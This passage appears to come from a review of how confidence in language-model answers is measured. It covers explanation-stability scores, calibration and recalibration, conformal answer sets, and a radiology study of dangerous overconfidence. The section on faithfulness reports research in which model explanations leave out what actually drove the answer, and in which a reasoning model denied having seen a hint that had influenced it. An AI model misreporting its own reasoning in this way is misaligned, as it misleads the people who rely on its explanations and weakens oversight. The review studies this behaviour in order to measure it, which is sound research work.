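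Results for stated confidence are mixed. It improved for nearly all the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested, but in *The Cost of Reasoning* the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than the ordinary one on all four datasets. The way each study measured confidence may explain the difference. *The Cost of Reasoning* asked for a yes or no after the answer and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Because that word comes at the end of a chain of thought, the reasoning may narrow its probability in the same way. Yoon and colleagues had the model choose from ten confidence bands, which leaves more room to express doubt. This explanation needs a direct test, since the studies also used different models and only one used images.

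Task type has a smaller effect. When Qwen3-VL-8B only had to name the breed of a cat or dog in a picture, reasoning slightly lowered its accuracy and halved the rejection ratio of answer agreement, from 0.525 to 0.264. Reasoning may add mostly noise unless the problem has steps that can go wrong in different ways, in which case the variation may be useful. But task type can't explain the whole conflict. On simple factual questions, Yoon and colleagues found better stated confidence with reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning often led to more errors.

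Those two findings are compatible, because one study compared reasoning models with ordinary models and the other compared long reasoning with longer reasoning. A model may benefit from considering a few alternatives but gain nothing from thousands more words.

The type of model mainly affects the size of the effect. On three of the four picture datasets, reasoning training harmed the reliability of the answer probability more than a prompt to reason did. Consistent with this, Althoubi found that high answer probabilities went with errors in Qwen3, a text-only model, once reasoning was turned on.

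The stability score averages the answer probability over several explanations. Reasoning tends to make answer probability a less reliable measure of confidence, but the averaging works more like measuring agreement. The score would therefore probably still be useful if writing an explanation commits the model to an answer. It would become more like a weighted vote, which predicts errors reasonably well without the extra calls to the model.

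### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

A more basic objection is that explanations often leave out what produced the answer. Turpin and others showed this in 2023, in a study that *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes as the foundational demonstration for modern language models. Features of the prompt changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned those features. Chen and others extended the work to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In some cases, a model denied having seen a hint that had demonstrably influenced its answer.

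Later evidence is more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study by Feng and others in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. That study used only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer, on one dataset. The usual test also defines faithfulness narrowly. The researcher adds a hint, keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It might omit one influence and still contain steps that the answer depended on, like the steps in Garcia's maths problems.

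Even if explanations are often unfaithful, their stability can still indicate whether an answer is correct. A confidence score only has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and an explanation can help with that without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has memorized a fact and generates a made-up justification for it. The explanation is unfaithful, but if the model gives the memorized answer every time and varies its answer when it has memorized nothing relevant, stability will still track correctness.

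Other signals require no assumption about what the text reports. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how a model's uncertainty changed from word to word through a chain of reasoning. On maths and logic problems, the shape of the resulting curve strongly predicted whether the final answer was right, although the method did not test whether the reasoning was valid or sincere.

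If a model's explanations can be unfaithful, we can't read a high score as the strength of the model's reasons. A score of 0.9 may come from an argument that determined the answer or from a habit that the explanation leaves out. This may not matter to someone who only wants to decide which answers to check, but a doctor who treats the stable explanation as the reason for a diagnosis could be seriously misled.

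A hidden bias can also inflate the stability score. Suppose that, whenever a model hasn't learned the answer to a four-option question, it chooses the first option 90% of the time and writes a plausible argument for it. All five samples will give that option 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, only a quarter of these unanimous answers will be right. Even if the arguments mention different facts and never refer to position, they will all support the same option, so the stability score will be close to 1.

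The plausibility ratings may not reveal a hidden bias, since each argument may look reasonable on its own. Shuffling the options between samples would expose a bias towards a position, but no single change exposes every bias. For a more general test, a researcher could add a wrong hint to questions that the model normally gets right and compare the stability scores with and without it. If the model switches to the hinted answer and the score stays high, the method has failed to detect the hint's influence.

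### Taking the answer out

A user can check how much a stability score depends on copying by removing the stated answer from each explanation before the answer step. The check needs a few hundred questions with known answers:

1. Run the method as usual and keep the explanations, the ratings and the scores.
2. Make a copy of each explanation without its stated answer. Remove the option letter, the wording of the option, and any closing sentence that announces the result.
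3. Make a second copy in which the same number of random words is missing.
4. Repeat only the answer step on both copies, with the original ratings as weights, and score the same answers as before.
5. Compare the AUROC of the three scores with that of a weighted vote, which counts the answer that each original explanation states.

With five explanations per question, this takes ten more short calls. If the original score ranks the questions almost exactly as the vote does, the answer step is mostly copying the answers stated in the explanations. If the score without stated answers does better than both, the copying was hiding useful information, as it did on OK-VQA. If the score without stated answers does much worse, and removing random words does little harm, most of the original score's value came from the stated answers.

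If an explanation for a multiple-choice question discusses all four options, removing only the chosen one leaves a gap that gives the answer away. The safest approach is to replace every option's letter and wording with the same neutral phrase, although this can make the argument hard to follow. Numbers in a calculation are even harder to remove, because the final result may also appear in an intermediate step.

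The replacement text can itself affect the answer. When Garcia replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen 2.5 7B put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still only 27%, compared with 61% with the answer line present. Qwen 2.5 32B, by contrast, answered all 100 problems correctly from the steps alone. A sensible check is therefore to try two different replacements and trust the result only if they agree.

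Removing the stated answer from an explanation can't remove an answer that the argument implies, and it shouldn't. The argument that meltwater exactly fills the space left by the ice still implies an unchanged water level after the final sentence stating that answer is removed. If the model becomes confident again from the argument alone, then the argument is producing the confidence, as the method assumes. The argument may still be wrong, and only comparison with known answers can show whether it is.

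## Whether stability scores can be read as probabilities

A stability score is a weighted average of the probabilities the model assigns to an answer after reading each of its own explanations. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so only questions with known answers can show whether about 80% of answers that score 0.8 are right. On GPT-3.5, Becker and Soatto's score was less well calibrated than answer agreement.

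### The defence that new questions may differ

Becker and Soatto print their ECE results in red and argue that the measure is misleading. They say calibration assumes that old and new questions come from the same distribution, which nobody can confirm or refute when a new question arrives. In their view, ECE therefore mixes the uncertainty about the answer that they want to measure with unquantifiable uncertainty about this assumption.

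They are right that good calibration on old questions doesn't guarantee it on new ones, but this can't explain why answer agreement had a lower ECE than either version of the stability score on all five of their datasets. On physics, for example, its ECE was 0.127, compared with 0.186 and 0.167. They tested both methods on the same questions and the same default answers, using the same model, and neither method involved fitting anything to labelled questions. Any mismatch between the test questions and the model's training data was therefore the same for both.

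The argument would also count against the results on which the method did well, because a high AUROC on 250 old questions predicts a good ranking of new questions only if the new questions are similar enough to the old ones.

Their other objection is that ECE depends on the model's accuracy and on the choice of bins. This is fair for GPT-4's physics answers, 92% of which were right. Giving every answer a score of 0.92 would have produced an ECE of 0, lower than the stability score's 0.083, without identifying any errors. But the objection doesn't explain the GPT-3.5 gap either, because both methods scored equally accurate answers and used ten bins.

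The method itself is the more likely cause. In the GPT-3.5 ablation, using answer probabilities instead of vote counts raised the average ECE, and so did weighting the votes by plausibility. When the weights are uneven, a few explanations determine most of the score, which may push it towards 0 or 1.

### What sets the scale

Several settings, including temperature, change the score without changing the model. In the earlier example with three possible one-word answers, agreement was 91% at a temperature of 0.5 and 52% at a temperature of 2, and these can't both be the probability that the answer is right.

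With five samples, a vote share can only be a multiple of 20%, so it can't express a 73% or 95% chance. A small sample also inflates the share of the winning answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one of them must get at least three of the five votes, and the winner's average share is 0.69. With 25 samples, that average falls to 0.58. Scoring an answer chosen in advance, as Becker and Soatto do, avoids this bias but not the random noise. Their ECE fell gradually on all five datasets as they increased the number of explanations from one to five.

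Changing the prompt can improve or worsen calibration. With GPT-4, switching from the default prompt to the step-by-step one lowered the ECE on MedQA from 0.158 to 0.107 but raised it on law from 0.262 to 0.309.

Agreement between samples is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the samples tend to make the same errors. Suppose five experts choose between two answers, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they all agree, they are right 99.9% of the time. If they all learned the answer from one textbook with the same 80% accuracy, their agreement would leave the figure at 80%. Samples from one model are closer to the second case because they share the same training.

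The runs themselves can also be correlated, for example if the provider updates the model partway through. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, approximates the effective number of samples as

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where K is the actual number and ρ is the correlation between runs. Ten samples with a correlation of 0.2 are worth only about 3.6 independent ones.

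### Rescaling the score

The scale is partly arbitrary, so users can recalibrate it. To do this, they collect questions with known answers, check how often the model's answers at each score were right, and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities.

Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a s + b)))

where s is the original score, and a and b are two numbers chosen to fit the labelled answers. With only two numbers to estimate, it needs relatively few labels, but it can't correct errors that don't fit this shape.

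Isotonic regression fits a curve that cannot fall as the score rises, so it merges two neighbouring scores if the higher one has lower accuracy. For example, if equally large groups of answers with scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 were right 50%, 40% and 90% of the time, their new scores would be 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. The method's flexibility requires more labels. Mouzouni writes that classical recalibration needs access to the model's probabilities, but both of these methods work on any numerical score, including a share of votes.

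In the ten-question example, where six correct answers scored 0.95 and four wrong ones 0.90, isotonic regression maps 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0. The usual version of Platt scaling is fitted to targets slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 to avoid overfitting, and it maps the same scores to 0.875 and 0.167. Neither method changes the ranking.

If the model makes a self-consistent error on an eleventh question, and that wrong answer also scores 0.95, any curve must give it the same new score as the six correct answers. The best score for these seven answers is 6/7, or about 0.86, because six of them are correct.

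| Questions and scores | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten questions, original scores | 0.39 | 1 |
| Ten questions, Platt scaling | 0.14 | 1 |
| Ten questions, isotonic regression | 0 | 1 |
| Eleven questions, original scores | 0.39 | 0.9 |
| Eleven questions, isotonic regression | 0 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the score is perfectly calibrated on these questions, and 0.86 is a valid probability for the group of seven. From the score, a user can expect one error among the seven answers but can't tell which one is wrong. More generally, Platt scaling with a positive *a* never changes the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change it slightly by creating ties, but it can't separate answers that started with the same score.

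The table makes both methods look better than they are because it uses the same questions for fitting and testing. In practice, the estimates are uncertain. If 50 labelled answers have a given score and 80% of them are right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 500 answers, it is 3.5 points.

### When the questions or the evidence change

A recalibration curve can fail badly on harder questions. In the ProbeGuard study, unanimous answers were right about 87% of the time on MedQA but only 21% on the expert-level questions, so a user who relied on the MedQA figure would have been about 66 percentage points too confident there. ChainUQ reduced ECE by refitting its second stage on labelled questions from each new dataset.

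This supports Becker and Soatto's warning about new questions, but not their claim that the assumption can't be tested. It can't be tested for a single new question, but someone who expects thousands of similar questions can label a few hundred and check whether it holds. To test whether a curve fitted on one subject works on another, a researcher could fit it on medicine, apply it unchanged to law, and compare its expected calibration error there with that of a curve fitted on law.

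Accuracy at a given score can also change when the questions stay the same but the text supplied with them changes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 openly available models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. They drew 20 samples per question from 31 models and, to save compute, three or five from the other three. The prompt asked for only the letter of the answer, so the study measures the stability of answers, not explanations.

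Their confidence score is based on entropy. If p_a is the share of samples that choose option a and the question has m options,

confidence = 1 − (−Σ_a p_a ln p_a) / ln(m + 1)

where the extra 1 allows for invalid replies. Wind and colleagues state that this is a measure of stability and not a calibrated probability. On a four-option question, a split of 16 votes to 4 gives a confidence of 0.69 and a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.798. A confidence of 0.80 therefore takes at least 19 votes out of 20, or a vote share of 0.95.

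A radiologist labeled an option high-risk if choosing it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, and unsafe, a stricter label, if it directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. Wind and colleagues count a wrong answer as dangerously overconfident if it has either label and a confidence of at least 0.80. These are the average percentages of questions over the 34 models.

| Text supplied with the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
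|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Clean evidence plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Passages from one search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

A radiologist who knew the correct answer wrote the clean evidence, an explanation typically about 30 words long. The results therefore show the best that evidence could do, not what a hospital could expect from a search. The clean evidence reduced dangerous overconfidence in all 34 models. A single distracting sentence then raised the average rate of overconfidence of this kind from 1.6% to 2.3%, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

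The multi-step search result is more worrying. Compared with a single search, multi-step search produced more correct answers but also increased dangerous overconfidence. Compared with no evidence, it reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18.

Good evidence reduced the number of errors far more than it reduced the models' confidence in the errors that remained. Average confidence in high-risk wrong answers was 87.8% without evidence and 85.4% with clean evidence. Dividing the last column of the table by the one before it suggests that, in each condition, roughly 60% to 80% of high-risk errors would pass the 0.80 cut-off. This is approximate because the last column uses the majority answer and includes unsafe options, while the column before it uses a single answer at temperature 0.

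A correction for one condition would also be wrong for another, even on the same questions. Without evidence, average confidence was 92.9%, about 19 points above accuracy. With clean evidence and a distracting sentence, it was 97.3%, 5 points above accuracy. Subtracting 19 points from every score would correct the average in the first condition but make it about 14 points too low in the second.

The exact rates of harm are uncertain because a second radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and tended to mark more options as high-risk. The comparison between conditions is more reliable, since Wind and colleagues used the first radiologist's labels throughout.

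### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Instead of attaching a probability to one answer, conformal prediction gives the user a set of answers and limits how often the set misses the correct one. The user first needs a number for each labelled question that shows how far down the model's list the correct answer was. With repeated samples, this can be the answer's rank in the vote. If n is the number of labelled questions and α is the error rate the user will accept, the user sorts the ranks from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

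k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new question, the set contains every answer up to that rank.

Suppose that, on 99 labelled questions, the correct answer came first in the vote 84 times, second eight times and third four times, and never appeared in the other three. For an error rate of 10%, k is 90 and the 90th-lowest rank is two, so the user keeps the two most common answers. For 5%, k is 95 and the user keeps three. For 1%, k is 99, which falls among the questions where the correct answer never appeared, so the user would have to keep every possible answer.

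This works because, if the new question comes from the same source as the old ones, its rank is equally likely to be any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. The formal requirement, exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new questions would not change their joint probabilities. The guarantee then holds however poor the model is, though a poor model needs larger sets.

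The guarantee is also an average over questions. A method with 90% coverage, where 90% of its sets contain the correct answer, might cover 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The guarantee depends on new questions being similar to old ones, the assumption Becker and Soatto object to.

### Certifying a model by its votes

Mouzouni uses this procedure to certify a model for a particular task. The procedure needs only the text of the answers. In the main experiments, Mouzouni sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 and ranked them by votes.

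The paper also shows when more samples help. If the correct answer has a probability p above ½, the chance that it fails to win the vote is at most exp(−2K(p − ½)²), where K is the number of samples. For p = 0.7, 58 samples are enough to bring this below 1%. Mouzouni states that when p is ½ or less, more samples make the wrong answer look more certain. This is too broad, because a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 will still win against three wrong ones at 0.2 each, given enough samples.

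These are the results for GPT-4.1 with a target coverage of 90%. The last column gives the share of questions for which no sample was correct.

| Dataset | Labelled questions | Largest set allowed | Average set | Coverage | Never correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 95.6% | 2.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 408 | 1 | 1.00 | 97.6% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 500 | 2 | 1.11 | 83.8% | 15.2% |
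| BigBench (film choices) | 125 | 2 | 1.10 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 2 | 1.32 | 70.7% | 26.8% |

Coverage missed the target on three of the five datasets. When the correct answer is missing from the samples on more than 10% of the labelled questions, the procedure requires the set to include every possible answer. The experiments included only answers that the model had given, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applied. Mouzouni emphasises that coverage was at least 96% on questions where at least one sample was correct, but nobody can identify those questions in advance.

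Much of the shortfall on MMLU comes from questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The sets could hold at most two answers and averaged 1.11, so GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all ten samples on about 89% of the questions. The sets missed the correct answer on 81 of 500 questions, and at least 40 of those misses must have been unanimous. Other tables in the paper give a coverage of about 98% on MMLU, possibly because they leave out the questions that the model never answered correctly.

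The results for TruthfulQA and HumanEval need more caution because the method grouped those answers by whether they passed a correctness check, not by their content. A judge model labeled the TruthfulQA answers correct or incorrect, and the HumanEval programs were run against tests. Someone who could make these checks on a new question would have little need for a vote, since the checks assess each answer directly.

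The paper's headline figure is a reliability level for each model and task, such as 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. It is the number of labelled questions on which the most common answer was correct, divided by n + 1, where n is the number of labelled questions, so it almost equals the accuracy of the vote. Mouzouni presents it as a guaranteed lower bound, but the theorem requires the user to fix the error rate in advance, and the reliability level is calculated from the labelled results. It will therefore exceed the true accuracy by chance about half the time. With 50 human checks, the minimum the paper suggests, its standard error at 90% accuracy is about 4 percentage points. The reliability level also applies to the whole task, so an answer with ten votes out of ten gets the same figure as one with four.

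### Including the reasoning in the guarantee

A set can contain the correct answer even if the model reached it by a bad argument. *Quantifying and Understanding Uncertainty in Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhao and Huai, 2026) proposes a method, CoRAP, that counts a set as a failure unless it contains a correct answer with valid reasoning.

For each question, the model writes up to 16 responses. The program keeps a response if the average log-probability of its words is above a threshold. It stops sampling early when the best response so far passes two further thresholds, one for that average and one for the probability of the answer given the reasoning.

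Li and colleagues choose the thresholds by trying many combinations on labelled questions and testing statistically whether each keeps the failure rate below α. They correct for the number of tests and pick the passing combination with the smallest sets, or give no result if none passes. If the labelled and new questions are drawn independently from the same distribution, this guarantees a failure rate of at most α on new questions, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of labelled questions.

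The final threshold uses a kind of probability that can reflect only the model's commitment to its own text. This doesn't undermine CoRAP's guarantee, because the labelled questions are used to determine how informative each threshold is. An uninformative threshold would lead to larger sets or no result. The guarantee does depend on the rule for which reasoning counts as valid, and it would be much less meaningful if that rule accepted persuasive but faulty arguments.

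Li and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions about images, with 1,500 labelled questions and 100 test questions from each, and repeated each experiment eight times. They report failure rates below the target at α = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but these targets are loose. At α = 0.4, coverage need only be 60%, so in up to 40% of cases no response in the set would combine a correct answer with valid reasoning. In the other cases, the user would still have to work out which response did. At this level, the average set on the CLEVR-Math dataset contained 2.76 responses, compared with 5.00 for an earlier conformal method.
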